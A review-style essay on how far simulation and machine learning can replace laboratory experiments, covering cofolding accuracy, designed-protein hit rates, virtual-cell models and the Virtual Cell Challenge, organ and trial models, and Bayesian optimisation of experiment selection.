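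Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, measured how much the models' accuracy depends on similarity to their training data. They collected 2,600 protein–ligand structures released after September 2021, the training cutoff of AlphaFold 3 and three similar models, and sorted them by how closely each resembled a training structure in both the pocket and the ligand's position. A prediction counted as correct if the ligand lay within 2 ångströms of its measured position (a typical bond between carbon atoms is about 1.5) and its contacts with the protein were right. All four models did worse as the structures became less familiar. They usually found the right pocket but placed the ligand wrongly in it. Boltz-2 was trained on over 25,000 additional structures, which made more of the test cases familiar but did not seem to improve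 its predictions for the unfamiliar ones.

Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) got a more favourable result in *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*. They had 489 unpublished, good-quality crystal structures of different ligands bound to Mac1, part of a coronavirus protein. AlphaFold 3 placed about 70% of the ligands within 2 ångströms, and Boltz-2 placed 53%. Docking, an older method that fits each molecule into a fixed pocket and scores the fit with simple energy formulas, placed 40%. AlphaFold 3 did no worse on ligands that differed from those in its training data.

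The two results are compatible because Mac1 itself was not new to the models. Up to 326 of the team's earlier Mac1 structures were public before the training cutoffs. A drug company in the middle of a project is in much the same position, with a well-studied protein and a stream of new compounds. Co-folding is a reasonable tool there, though AlphaFold 3 missed changes in the protein's shape, predicting none of the 20 cases in which a loop of Mac1 swung open.

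The strength of binding was harder to predict. For 202 of the ligands, Boltz-2's estimates had a correlation of 0.6 with the measured potency, where 1 would be perfect, but they were off by 1.6 kcal/mol on average, or about a factor of 15 in potency. Most overestimated the potency. The team reduced the error to 0.7 kcal/mol by fitting a straight line to correct the estimates, while guessing the average potency for every compound would have given an error of 0.93 kcal/mol. A laboratory has to measure the potency of some compounds before it can make this correction.

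Kim and colleagues then tried the models on a more typical filtering task. Three earlier projects had used docking to pick molecules from libraries of 138 million to 1.7 billion, and had tested between 506 and 1,293 of them in the laboratory. The team measured how often each method scored a randomly chosen binder above a randomly chosen non-binder, where chance is 50%. Boltz-2 reached 83.8% on one target against 78.8% for docking, tied with docking at about 71% on another, and reached 68.1% against 76.5% on the third. AlphaFold 3's confidence score did worse than both on all three. The comparison favoured docking, because docking had chosen the molecules, but docking is also about ten thousand times faster.

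On little-studied proteins, very crude methods can compete with Boltz-2. *MIRAGE* (Yazdani-Jahromi, Padhi and Garibay, 2026) reports that for protein families with five or fewer known structures, Boltz-2's correlation with measured binding was 0.31, against 0.51 for a simple statistical model that used no three-dimensional structure. With only 189 complexes, that difference could be due to chance. On 643 new compounds for a single target, ranking the molecules by weight gave a correlation of 0.47, and Boltz-2 gave 0.40. Larger molecules tend to bind more tightly, so a useful model has to do better than ranking by weight.

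*STORM* (2026) gives similar evidence from a wider set of proteins. It cites a correlation of about 0.34 for Boltz-2 on a test of 278 proteins that separates older data from newer, compared with 0.62 to 0.66 on the standard benchmarks. Affinity prediction therefore works best where chemists have already made many measurements, much as the filters for new crystals did best near known compounds.

### Hit rates of designed proteins

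Protein design has a stronger record. The task is to invent a protein that binds a chosen target, for use as a drug, a sensor or a research tool. In *Design of protein-binding proteins from the target structure alone* (2022), researchers designed small proteins for 13 sites on 12 natural proteins, relying mainly on computed energies. They had to test 15,000 to 100,000 designs per site. Bennett and colleagues reanalysed ten of the targets and counted between 1 and 584 binders for each.

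Bennett and colleagues identified two ways a design can fail. The chain may not fold into the intended shape, or it may fold correctly but not bind its target. They ran each designed sequence through AlphaFold 2, the predecessor of AlphaFold 3, and kept it only if the program predicted the intended complex with high confidence. For each of four new targets, they tested about 15,000 designs chosen by energy and 5,000 chosen by AlphaFold 2. On the two targets where the energy-chosen set contained any binders, the AlphaFold 2 set had success rates 8 and 30 times higher. The AlphaFold 2 set also contained binders for the other two targets. Even so, fewer than 1% of the designs bound.

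Later methods also use networks to create the designs. One network generates a protein backbone that fits the target, another finds an amino-acid sequence for it, and a structure predictor checks the result. This moves much of the screening into the computer. *Sequence and structural determinants of efficacious de novo chimeric antigen receptors* describes generating 20,000 to 30,000 structures for a single cancer target with one such tool before filtering them.

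Laboratories now have to make far fewer proteins. *BoltzGen* reports testing 15 or fewer designs against each of nine targets unlike any protein with a known bound structure. Designs for ordinary proteins yielded nanomolar binders for two-thirds of the targets, as did designs for nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* reports a 16% hit rate for antibodies designed by the model Chai-2, with up to 20 designs for each of 52 targets. Chai-2's developer, Chai Discovery, says in its press release that almost half of the targets yielded a hit. Both reports come from the models' developers.

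Shanehsazzadeh's study at Anthropic is also a developer's own report, but two outside laboratories made and measured the proteins without knowing which model had designed them or how it had ranked them. Two versions of the AI model Claude worked from a human-written protocol of 16,000 words. They chose the binding sites, ran public design tools and delivered 30 ranked designs per target after one or two days of computing. Of the 1,320 designs with usable measurements, 354 (27%) bound, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one binder.

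| Work | Designs tested per target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Design of protein-binding proteins from the target structure alone* | 15,000–100,000 | 1 to 584 binders per target |
| Bennett and colleagues | About 20,000 | 1 to 17 binders per target |
| *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* | Up to 20 | 16% of designs bound |
| *BoltzGen* | Up to 15 | Nanomolar binders for two-thirds of nine targets |
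| Shanehsazzadeh | 30 per campaign | 27% of designs bound; binders for 14 of 15 targets |

The rows differ in their targets and in what counts as binding, but these differences can't explain a change this large. One protein, the immune receptor IL-7Rα, appears in both the 2022 work and the Claude study. The 2022 hit rate on it was at most 4%, even assuming the most binders found for any target and the fewest designs tested. In the Claude study, 49 of 90 designs bound it. The Claude study did benefit from several years of published work on such targets, and Shanehsazzadeh notes that most of the proteins in it are well characterised.

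Filtering also helped within each target. Of the designs that Claude ranked first, 49% bound. In 27 of 41 ranked lists, a laboratory that tested only the top five would have found a binder. But the scores were a poor predictor of when every design for a target would fail. None of the 90 designs for a bacterial sugar-binding protein worked, though they scored almost as well as the designs for much easier targets. The scores were also only weakly related to binding strength.

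In the campaign formula, *N* has fallen by a factor of several hundred or more. The saving in time is probably much smaller, because the older projects tested their designs in bulk. They put each design on the surface of a yeast cell, mixed tens of thousands of cells together, and used a few rounds of sorting to pick out those that stuck to the target. With 30 candidates, a group can skip building such a library and order the proteins from a contract laboratory. The newer methods may also save rounds of improvement later. *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association* reports that older designs usually needed several such rounds before they bound tightly. By contrast, 90 of Claude's 354 binders had a *K*d below 10 nanomolar from the start.

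### What still needs a laboratory

Some predictions already replace experiments. Kim and colleagues cite projects that searched for new ligands using protein structures predicted by AlphaFold 2. These projects found about as many ligands, of similar quality, as searches that used measured structures. A team searching for ligands can therefore often skip crystallising the protein, which might take months. Predictions of binding strength are less reliable, and all the protein design projects above needed laboratory tests to establish which designs bound.

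A prediction of binding also doesn't tell a chemist how to make the molecule. This matters less for proteins, because cells or cell extracts can build almost any sequence from a piece of DNA. In the Claude study, one of the two laboratories returned results for 1,296 designs, of which only 61 had failed to express. There is no such general method for small drug molecules. Each may need its own synthesis, and Coley points out that this can take months or years. Protein design is therefore unusually well suited to using simulation as a filter, since the remaining experiment is fairly standard.

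Poor solubility often causes even protein designs to fail. *Evaluating zero‐shot prediction of monomeric protein design success* pooled 614 designs from 11 studies that aimed only for a stable, soluble protein of the right shape. Of these designs, 269 met all the criteria. Among the failures, 65% were insoluble or clumped together, and 16% expressed poorly.

Binding also doesn't guarantee the desired effect in a cell. *Validation and analysis of 12,000 AI-driven CAR-T designs* describes a competition in which teams designed proteins to bind CD20, a marker on some cancer cells. The organisers built the 12,000 designs into the receptors of immune cells and checked which made the cells multiply in response to CD20. Only 707 (about 6%) clearly did, and the rate ranged from 0.6% to 38.4% between teams. The organisers then had to test the best candidates one by one to see whether the immune cells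 killed their targets.

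## Simulating cells, organs and patients

A drug that binds its target must also have a useful effect inside a cell, and the physics used to simulate crystals and proteins is much less helpful for predicting that effect. A cell contains thousands of kinds of molecules that make, modify and destroy one another, and biologists have measured the speeds of only some of these reactions. Modellers therefore either build a cell in software from its known parts, or train a neural network on measurements of real cells in which researchers have switched off or altered genes.

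### Building a cell from its parts

A mechanistic whole-cell model computes how the contents of a cell change as they interact. The first such model simulated *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a parasitic bacterium with only 525 genes. According to the review *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype*, the modellers divided the cell into 28 modules, such as metabolism and DNA repair, and solved each one separately for every second of the cell's life. Simulating one cell division took ten hours on 128 processor cores, about as long as the real bacterium takes to divide.

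The model therefore saves no time on a single cell, but it shows the amount of every molecule throughout, and a group with enough processors can run many variants at once. Karr, Sanghvi and colleagues (2012), in *A Whole-Cell Computational Model Predicts Phenotype from Genotype*, disabled the model's genes one at a time. In 79% of cases, the model correctly predicted whether the bacterium could live without the gene. This result is modest because most of the genes are essential. The review counts 382, so guessing "essential" every time would be right for about 73% of the genome.

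Much of the newer work concerns JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium that biologists made by synthesizing a *Mycoplasma* genome and removing most of what the cell could live without. It has 493 genes, 452 of which code for proteins. *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering* describes a model of the cell by Zaida Luthey-Schulten's group. Electron microscopy supplied the cell's shape and the positions of its ribosomes, and annotation or experiment supports 98% of the enzymatic reactions. The simulation is partly random because a cell may hold only one or two copies of a given RNA message, so the timing of that message's reactions varies by chance.

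The group's later model, described in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (2025), simulates the cell in three dimensions through its whole cycle of about 100 minutes. Each run takes days on graphics processors. The model reproduces the measured doubling time, messenger RNA lifetimes and number of ribosomes. But the group used microscope images to constrain how the simulated cell grows, so not all of the agreement is an independent prediction.

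Even in a cell this small, the functions of some genes are uncertain. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* recounts that when biologists published JCVI-syn3.0, the immediate predecessor of this bacterium, they could not give a specific function to 149 of its genes, about 31%. *Kinetic Modeling of the Genetic Information Processes in a Minimal Cell* lists 91 protein-coding genes in JCVI-syn3A as unclear. Researchers have since proposed functions for all 91, largely by inference from sequences and predicted structures. A model can predict the effect of removing a gene only if its builders know what the gene does, and a human cell has nearly 20,000 protein-coding genes.

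Simulating the same bacterium with molecular dynamics is even harder. According to *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell*, the method covers only short periods of a cell's cycle. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* describes a model half as wide as the real cell. It contains 7,193 proteins, but only the small molecules for which modellers already have parameters.

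### Learning from altered cells

A trained model learns from experimental data, so it doesn't need a list of reactions. The data come from Perturb-seq, in which researchers raise or lower the activity of chosen genes across a large pool of cells, then break the cells open and sequence the RNA in each one to see how active all the other genes were. Researchers often lower a gene's activity with CRISPR interference (CRISPRi), which blocks the gene without cutting the DNA. The model has to predict the outcome for a gene, a pair of genes or a type of cell that nobody has tested.

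One well-known model, GEARS, estimates the effect of perturbing an untested gene from what biologists know about related genes. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* reported that GEARS did better than an older network and two simple baselines, one of which assumed no change. Foundation models such as scGPT and scFoundation came later. Their developers first trained them on RNA data from millions of single cells, hoping they would learn how genes depend on one another.

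Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five foundation models and two other networks with much cruder methods. They began with data in which researchers had activated 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together. Each model trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the other half. The team repeated this with five random splits. The main baseline just adds the two single effects:

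*y*(A and B) = *y*(A) + *y*(B) − *y*(control)

where *y* is the logarithm of each gene's activity. This baseline uses no data on pairs at all, yet every deep-learning model had a substantially larger error.

Adding the separate effects of altering two genes can never reveal an interaction, in which altering both does something that the separate effects do not suggest. Finding interactions is a main reason for altering genes in pairs. The team found 5,035 among 124,000 possible cases, or about 4%. No model detected them better than a baseline that always predicts no change. For most genes, scGPT and two other foundation models each made the same prediction whichever pair researchers had activated.

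The other test concerned single genes absent from the training data. Here the team fitted a linear model,

*Y* ≈ *G W P*ᵀ + *b*

where *Y* is the table of measured activities, with a row for each gene measured and a column for each gene altered. *G* describes each measured gene by ten numbers, *P* describes each altered gene in a similar way, and *W* links the two. The last term, *b*, is each gene's average activity across all the training experiments. The team also tried *b* by itself, which gives the same prediction for every new gene. None of the deep-learning models consistently beat either method.

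The average does well partly because many different alterations put a cell under similar stress, so a typical response is a fair guess for a new alteration. The same linear model, with *P* taken from experiments on a different type of cell, consistently beat the other methods. Training on unaltered cells added little, but data from earlier alterations clearly helped.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, which they chose because the models' developers had used them. They also asked the developers to check their code, which makes a simple mistake in running the models less likely. *Systema* likewise found on ten datasets that averages perform about as well as three established models, and Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, reported a similar result from the drug company Pfizer.

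### The dispute over metrics

When a researcher alters one gene, most others hardly respond, so a model that predicts almost no change can score well on error averaged over all genes. Two replies from 2025, *Diversity by Design* and *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, argue that the deep models show real skill when measured with metrics that separate good predictions from uninformative ones. The metric can't be the whole explanation, because Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues got the same overall result when they repeated their test of gene pairs on only the most responsive genes.

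The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* considers the matter undecided and advises choosing a metric that suits the intended use. *The Metric Picks the Winner* (2026) reports the same problem in models that predict drug effects, where the choice of metric can reverse the models' ranking on unfamiliar chemicals.

The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, set up the Virtual Cell Challenge to settle such questions with unpublished data. For the 2025 contest, it measured about 300,000 human embryonic stem cells after lowering the activity of 300 genes. According to *PRiMeFlow* (2026), contestants could train on 150 of the genes, a public leaderboard used 50, and the final ranking used the remaining 100.

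Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* describes three scores. One was the mean absolute error over all genes, and another measured whether a model had identified the genes that respond. The third, the perturbation discrimination score, measured whether each prediction lay closer to its own experiment than to the others. Almost every entry did worse than the baseline on mean absolute error. The rules did not penalise this, so the leading teams concentrated on the other two scores.

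The discrimination score had a flaw, which a competing team analysed in *Effects of Distance Metrics and Scaling on the Perturbation Discrimination Score* (2025). The score measures distance by adding up the absolute differences between the predicted changes *p* and the measured changes *t*. If a team multiplies its predictions by a large number *c*, then for each gene with a nonzero prediction

|*c p* − *t*| = *c*|*p*| − sign(*p*) *t*.

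The term *c*|*p*| is the same for every experiment in the comparison, so it cannot affect which one is closest. The ranking depends only on whether the model predicted the right direction for each gene, and a team can raise its score by exaggerating its predictions. In *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2*, the blogger gmdbioinformatics (2025) reported that transformed random data sometimes outscored the top models.

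The institute replied that teams still needed real biological signal to identify the responding genes well, but acknowledged that models did not yet consistently beat naive baselines on all metrics. The winner, a team from BioMap Research, had fed statistical averages into its network because a purely AI-based approach did not reliably beat them. In *14th place in the Arc Virtual Cell Challenge*, pablormier reports that a small model that trained in minutes came 14th.

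### The 2026 results

The second contest was harder and closer to what biologists need. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that contestants received measurements of unaltered cells from six cell lines and a list of genes. They had to predict the effect of lowering each gene's activity, without data from any such experiment in those lines. Three lines were for practice and three for the final ranking, which combined six metrics.

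DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that the sequencing company Illumina won the contest with a score of 0.44, ahead of two independent researchers on 0.33 and the drug company Xaira on just under 0.33. The top five teams all started with results from real experiments that altered the same gene in another type of cell, and adjusted those results to the new cell. Such experiments were easy to find because public data from two other cell lines covered 298 of the 300 genes. Even Xaira, which had a foundation model trained on over 37 million cells, combined the model's output with earlier experiments.

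The institute analysed the ten best models in the practice round and found that they largely missed how responses differ between types of cell. When researchers lowered the activity of the same gene in different cell lines, the measured responses had a similarity of 0.55, but the models' predictions had similarities of 0.77 to 0.89. The models also predicted far too many effects. A typical experiment significantly changed 22 to 44 genes, whereas Illumina's model predicted about 500. David Burke, an adviser to the institute, said that current models add little to a direct measurement in another cell line.

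In *CellGemma*, Google DeepMind makes the stronger claim that its own model was the only one in its study to beat the average response on all 32 benchmark tests. The company and its academic partners also used the model to look for drugs that make thyroid cancer cells display more of a surface protein, so that engineered immune cells can find and kill them. The model screened nearly 20,000 genes and 15,000 drugs in software. Several of the drugs it ranked highly worked in the laboratory, and immune cells then eliminated tumour cells they could not clear before.

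This is useful evidence, because a new experiment could have contradicted the prediction. But the announcement doesn't include how many drugs failed, or how many successful ones an experienced biologist would have found with the same number of tests. Without those figures, nobody can calculate how many experiments the model saved.

There is also a gap between gene activity and cell behaviour. *How did we get a regression model to the top*, by Turbine, a company that took part in the 2025 challenge, calls RNA a fingerprint of the cell's hidden state. It recommends judging models on the final question, such as whether a drug kills a tumour cell. Turbine also thinks models with relevant data can already approach the reproducibility of laboratory measurements for some effects, although the challenge was too easy a test to prove more than that.

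### Hearts, livers and trial participants

Some models of organs predict better than models of cells, because they answer a much narrower question. The best example concerns drugs that disturb the rhythm of the heart. A heart muscle cell beats because charged atoms flow through channels in its membrane. The model computes the voltage *V* from the currents *I* through the different channels,

*C* d*V*/d*t* = −(*I*₁ + *I*₂ + …),

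where *C* is the membrane's capacity to store charge. Researchers measure how strongly a drug blocks each channel, reduce the matching currents in the model, and see whether the cell still resets properly after a beat. If it doesn't, the drug may cause a dangerous arrhythmia called torsades de pointes.

In *Human In Silico Drug Trials Demonstrate Higher Accuracy than Animal Models in Predicting Clinical Pro-Arrhythmic Cardiotoxicity*, Passini, Britton and colleagues (2017) ran this test on 62 drugs. They used 1,213 versions of the cell, with currents of different strengths, to represent natural variation. The simulations classified 89% of the drugs correctly. The test was retrospective, because clinicians already knew the drugs' risks. The method also needs laboratory measurements of how each drug affects the channels, and it can't detect drugs that damage the heart in some other way. It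 could replace some tests on animal hearts, but not the experiments that supply its inputs.

An organ-on-chip is a physical experiment rather than a simulation. Living human cells grow in the channels of a small device while fluid flows past them, which makes them behave more like cells in the body. Ewart, Apostolou and colleagues (2022), in *Performance assessment and economic analysis of a human Liver-Chip for predictive toxicology*, tested 27 drugs on 870 chips without knowing which drugs were toxic. The chips detected 87% of the drugs that harm the liver and gave no false positives. However, many of the researchers worked for Emulate, which sells the chips, and 27 drugs are too few to show that false positives are rare. In terms of the campaign formula, a chip may make each result more informative about people, but someone still has to grow the cells and wait for them to respond.

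The term "simulated patients" can refer to two kinds of study. In one, engineers compute how a device would work in many different bodies. *In-silico trial of intracranial flow diverters replicates and expands insights from conventional clinical trials* (Sarrami-Foroushani et al., 2021) simulated a stent that slows the blood inside a bulge in a brain artery until the bulge clots. The simulation used 82 artery shapes, each at normal and at high blood pressure. At normal pressure, the treatment succeeded in about 83% of simulated cases, compared with 75 to 87% in three real trials. Like Anandkumar's catheter, the stent suits simulation unusually well because its success depends mainly on fluid flow. Agreement on the average success rate also doesn't show that the model was right about any particular patient.

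A "digital twin" in a drug trial is a statistical forecast of how one participant would fare without the new drug. *Using AI-generated digital twins to boost clinical trial efficiency in Alzheimer's disease* (2025) compared such forecasts with how patients' scores on cognitive tests changed over 96 weeks. The correlations were 0.30 to 0.39. Squaring them gives the share of the variation between patients that the forecasts accounted for, which was only 9 to 15%. By the study's estimate, a trial could therefore enrol 9 to 15% fewer people. The twin doesn't predict what the new drug does, so the trial still has to treat patients to find out.

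These results address different questions and can't be compared directly, but they suggest that a system's size matters less than the number of unknown steps between cause and outcome. A heart cell's rhythm depends on a few channels that laboratories can measure one by one. Alzheimer's disease develops over years through processes that researchers only partly understand, in people with different genes, illnesses and habits. Adding levels of the body to a model usually adds parameters that nobody has measured, and errors at one level carry over to the next.

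People and cells also vary in how they respond. In the final of the 2026 challenge, an alteration typically changed 102 genes in a brain cancer cell line, against 25 and 32 in the other two lines, and the models did markedly worse on the brain cancer line. Infobae's *Qué son las células virtuales y por qué generan optimismo* (2026) reports that Eric Xing, a co-founder of GenBio.AI, hopes doctors will one day try drugs on a virtual cell of the individual patient. That would require models to capture differences between cells that the best ones still miss.

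### Whether more data will close the gap

Many defenders of virtual cells accept these failures and blame a shortage of data. Biohub (2026), a non-profit research organisation, wrote in April that an accurate model of the cell would need orders of magnitude more data than exists, and committed $500 million to the effort. In October, Biohub's *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data* (2026) put the total at $1.8 billion, which appears to include over $500 million of earlier federal spending on existing data. Biohub's head of science, Alex Rives, said an accurate model could let scientists "perform experiments digitally". Tahoe Therapeutics is generating data on more than 120 million cells with Biohub and the Arc Institute.

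There is some evidence that this will help. The best method in Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' comparison learned from earlier alterations of genes. Illumina credits its victory partly to its own collection of such experiments, which spans more than 200 cell lines. It won by about 0.1 points, while only 0.02 separated the next six teams. But Illumina also had a new algorithm, so we can't tell from the contest how much of its lead came from data. The two researchers in second place had no laboratory. They cleaned up and combined 222 public datasets, and still beat Xaira, which had a much larger private collection.

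More of the same data may not be enough. Cellular Intelligence, a company that helped run a study of over 2,000 combinations of models, tasks and noise levels, reports that measurement noise limits what models can learn. Many current methods capture fewer than half of a cell's RNA molecules. Plesa (2026), in *AI for Bio Doesn't Need More Data*, points out that the standard method kills the cell and measures it once, so it can't show how that cell would have kept responding. He wants instruments that can follow living cells.

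Experiments also cannot cover every case. Choosing two genes from 20,000 gives about 200 million pairs, even for a single cell type, dose and timing. A model would have to predict most of the results from a small sample, including the interactions between genes that the deep-learning models failed to find.

The new datasets all come from laboratory work, so for now the defenders' plan moves experiments to an earlier stage. That could save much time, because laboratories can alter different genes in parallel without waiting for the result of each experiment, and thousands of later projects can reuse the data. The saving will be smallest for rare cell types and diseased tissues that biologists cannot grow outside the body. The Arc Institute names these among the cells for which it most wants predictions, but they are also the hardest to collect data from and to test predictions in.

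## Letting an algorithm choose the next experiment

Simulation saves the most laboratory work on compounds and proteins similar to those already studied. Where no model predicts reliably, a laboratory can still save experiments by using each result to help choose the next one. The standard method is Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model to weigh each possible experiment's predicted value against its uncertainty. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking self-driving labs*, reviewed how many experiments such algorithms save and found that almost all studies of self-driving laboratories use this method.

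Bayesian optimization is much older than self-driving laboratories. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) traces it to work by Kushner in 1964. It suits problems where tests are so slow or expensive that only a few hundred at most are practical, and where a small change in the conditions causes a small change in the result. Most successful applications have had no more than about 20 variables.

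### How the algorithm chooses

Suppose a chemist wants to find the temperature at which a reaction gives its highest yield. Let *x* be the temperature. With more variables, *x* becomes a list of settings, but the procedure stays the same:

1. Run a few experiments spread across the permitted range.
2. Fit a statistical model to the results. For every temperature, it gives a predicted yield and an uncertainty.
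3. Score each untested temperature with a formula called an acquisition function, and pick the one with the highest score.
4. Run that experiment.
5. Add the result to the data and return to step 2, until the budget runs out.

The model is nearly always a Gaussian process. Before it has any data, it gives every temperature the same expected yield, *m*, and the same standard deviation, *s*. It also assumes that nearby temperatures give similar yields. In a common version, the correlation between the yields at *x* and *x*′ is

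ρ = exp[−α(*x* − *x*′)²]

where α sets how quickly the similarity fades with distance. After a single measurement, a yield of *y*₁ at temperature *x*₁, the prediction and its uncertainty at any other temperature are

μ(*x*) = *m* + ρ(*y*₁ − *m*)

σ(*x*) = *s* √(1 − ρ²)

Close to the measurement, ρ is almost 1, so the model predicts nearly the measured yield with little uncertainty. Far away, ρ is almost 0 and the model falls back on its starting guess. Frazier gives the general formulas for any number of measurements:

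μ(*x*) = *m* + *k*ᵀ*K*⁻¹(*y* − *m*)

σ²(*x*) = *s*² − *k*ᵀ*K*⁻¹*k*

Here *y* lists the measured yields, *K* holds the covariances (*s*² times the correlation) between the tested temperatures, and *k* holds the covariances between those temperatures and *x*. The second formula is the original variance minus the reduction due to the data.

The most common acquisition function is expected improvement. This is the average amount by which the next experiment would beat the best yield so far, *f*best, counting any result that fails to beat it as zero. *Bayesian Optimisation* (2025) gives the formula as

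EI(*x*) = (μ − *f*best) Φ(*z*) + σ φ(*z*), with *z* = (μ − *f*best) / σ

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*, and φ(*z*) is the height of the bell curve at *z*. Expected improvement rises with both the predicted yield and the uncertainty.

To take a hypothetical case, the chemist expects a yield of about 40%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and a first run at 80 °C gives 60%. If yields 10 °C apart have a correlation of 0.8, the formulas give these values for three possible next runs:

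| Next run | Predicted yield | Uncertainty (points) | Chance of beating 60% | Expected improvement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 °C | 59% | 6.5 | 43% | 2.1 |
| 90 °C | 56% | 12 | 37% | 3.1 |
| 120 °C | 41% | 20 | 17% | 1.8 |

A rule based only on the chance of improvement would choose 85 °C, where any gain would probably be small. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) describes expected improvement as more satisfying because it also accounts for the size of the gain. Expected improvement selects 90 °C. Suppose the run at 90 °C gives 70%. The model's prediction for 100 °C then rises from 48% to 67%, and its uncertainty there falls from 18 points to 9. The algorithm then scores all the temperatures again.

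The algorithm usually has to estimate α from the same few results. Frazier warns that the estimate can be unreasonable. If the estimate makes the yield look smoother than it is, the algorithm can miss a narrow peak.

### Counting the experiments saved

The acceleration factor is the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a target, divided by the number the tested method needs:

AF = *n*reference / *n*tested

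The enhancement factor instead compares results. It is the tested method's best result after *n* experiments, divided by the reference method's best result after the same number.

Random search is a convenient reference because its performance is easy to calculate. If a share *p* of all possible conditions is good enough, the chance that *n* random experiments all miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An even chance of at least one hit therefore takes

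*n* = ln(1/2) / ln(1 − *p*)

experiments. For the best 1% of conditions, *n* is about 69. An algorithm with an acceleration factor of 6 would need about 12.

The algorithm has cut *N* in the campaign formula from 69 to 12. But unless it picks experiments in batches, it needs 12 rounds, whereas a well-equipped laboratory could run all 69 random experiments in one round.

The enhancement factor is harder to compare between projects. Adesiji and colleagues point out that it cannot exceed the best possible result divided by the median one. If half of all conditions yield at least 50%, no algorithm can score above 2. The factor also changes if someone adds a constant to every result, so an algorithm searching for a high melting point would score differently in Celsius and in kelvin. The acceleration factor has neither problem, but it depends on the target, and in the review's simulations it kept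 rising as the target got closer to the best possible result.

### The published factors

Adesiji and colleagues found 4,245 publications that mention both Bayesian optimisation and benchmarks, most of them from other fields. A narrower search for "self-driving lab" returned 111 studies, only 40% of which had tried to measure how well their algorithm performed. Their review includes 42 studies and 63 comparisons, and it tabulates 33 acceleration factors, which range from 1.3 to 100 with a median of 6.

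Many of the comparisons behind this median used a weak baseline. In 19 of the 33 cases the baseline was random search, and in six more it was a grid or another evenly spaced design. Another six compared one algorithm with another, and only two compared an algorithm with people. Yet the review calls human choice the state of the art outside self-driving laboratories. If chemists need half as many experiments as random search to reach the same target, an algorithm with a sixfold advantage over random search has only a threefold advantage over the chemists.

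Most of the comparisons also took place on a computer. The review distinguishes three kinds:

- In an experimental comparison, a team runs two separate physical campaigns, one with the algorithm and one with the reference method. The table labels seven factors this way.
- In a retrospective comparison (19 factors), the algorithm picks from experiments that somebody has already done, and the computer looks up the result.
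- In a computational comparison (seven factors), the results come from a simulation.

Retrospective tests use existing data, so a team can repeat them hundreds of times without new experiments. One used measurements of 2,121 catalysts and found savings of up to a factor of 20. But the algorithm can only choose conditions already in the data, which makes the search much smaller than a real one. The record factor of 100 also comes from a retrospective test. MacLeod and colleagues built a model from their measurements of palladium films and had the algorithm search it for the best trade-offs between conductivity and processing temperature. The algorithm needed 100 steps to match 10,000 random samples.

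The seven factors labelled experimental have a median of 18, well above the rest, but several need a closer look. One, by Fatehi and colleagues, seems to be in the wrong group because, according to the review's text, it used an existing dataset. Another, of 37.5, comes from a project by Bateni and colleagues on quantum dots, which are tiny light-emitting crystals. The team ran 150 evenly spread experiments and gave the results to the algorithm as training data. The algorithm then needed only four more steps to beat the best of the 150. Dividing 150 by 4 gives 37.5, but this leaves out the experiments the algorithm had learned from. With those included, the algorithm's campaign was slightly longer than the reference campaign.

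Two more of the seven come from a single project by Gongora and colleagues, who looked for the toughest design in a family of small structures. The reference was a grid of 600 designs, each tested three times. The algorithm's factor was 18 when the target was the best result from the grid, and 56 when the target was the best result the algorithm had reached in a fixed time. Both factors are correct, but they give very different impressions of the algorithm.

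The same group later gave its algorithm the predictions of a mechanical simulation before the first experiment, and the algorithm then needed a tenth as many experiments. The simulation didn't have to be accurate enough to replace a test, because the algorithm could correct the predictions as measurements came in.

### More variables and longer campaigns

Adesiji and colleagues report that acceleration factors tend to rise with the number of variables. This makes sense because random search gets worse very quickly as variables are added. Suppose the good conditions cover 30% of the range of each variable. With two variables, they make up 9% of all combinations, and random search needs 8 experiments for an even chance of finding one. With six variables, they make up 0.07%, and random search needs about 950 experiments for the same chance. An algorithm that learns how the result changes with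 each variable can avoid most of those experiments.

The published data follow this trend only loosely, however. The median factor in the review's table is about 3 for problems with three variables, 10 for four, 5 for five or six, and 9 for seven or more. These problems also differ in their targets and reference methods, so the number of variables may not explain even this loose trend.

The review found a more regular pattern in the enhancement factor, which usually peaked after 10 to 20 experiments per variable, or 50 to 100 experiments for a reaction with five variables. Before the peak, the algorithm's lead over random search grows as it learns from the results. After the peak, the algorithm has little room to improve, while random search keeps finding better conditions and slowly catches up. A laboratory that can test most of the possible combinations therefore gains little from having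 an algorithm choose among them.

### Algorithms against chemists

*Bayesian reaction optimization as a tool for chemical synthesis* (Shields, Stevens and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) describes the best-known comparison between an algorithm and people, which took the form of an online game. The task was to improve the yield of a palladium-catalysed reaction that the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb had used to make a drug candidate. Players could vary the base, solvent, temperature, concentration and ligand, a molecule that attaches to the palladium and changes how it reacts. The team had already run all 1,728 combinations in the laboratory, so each choice returned a measured yield.

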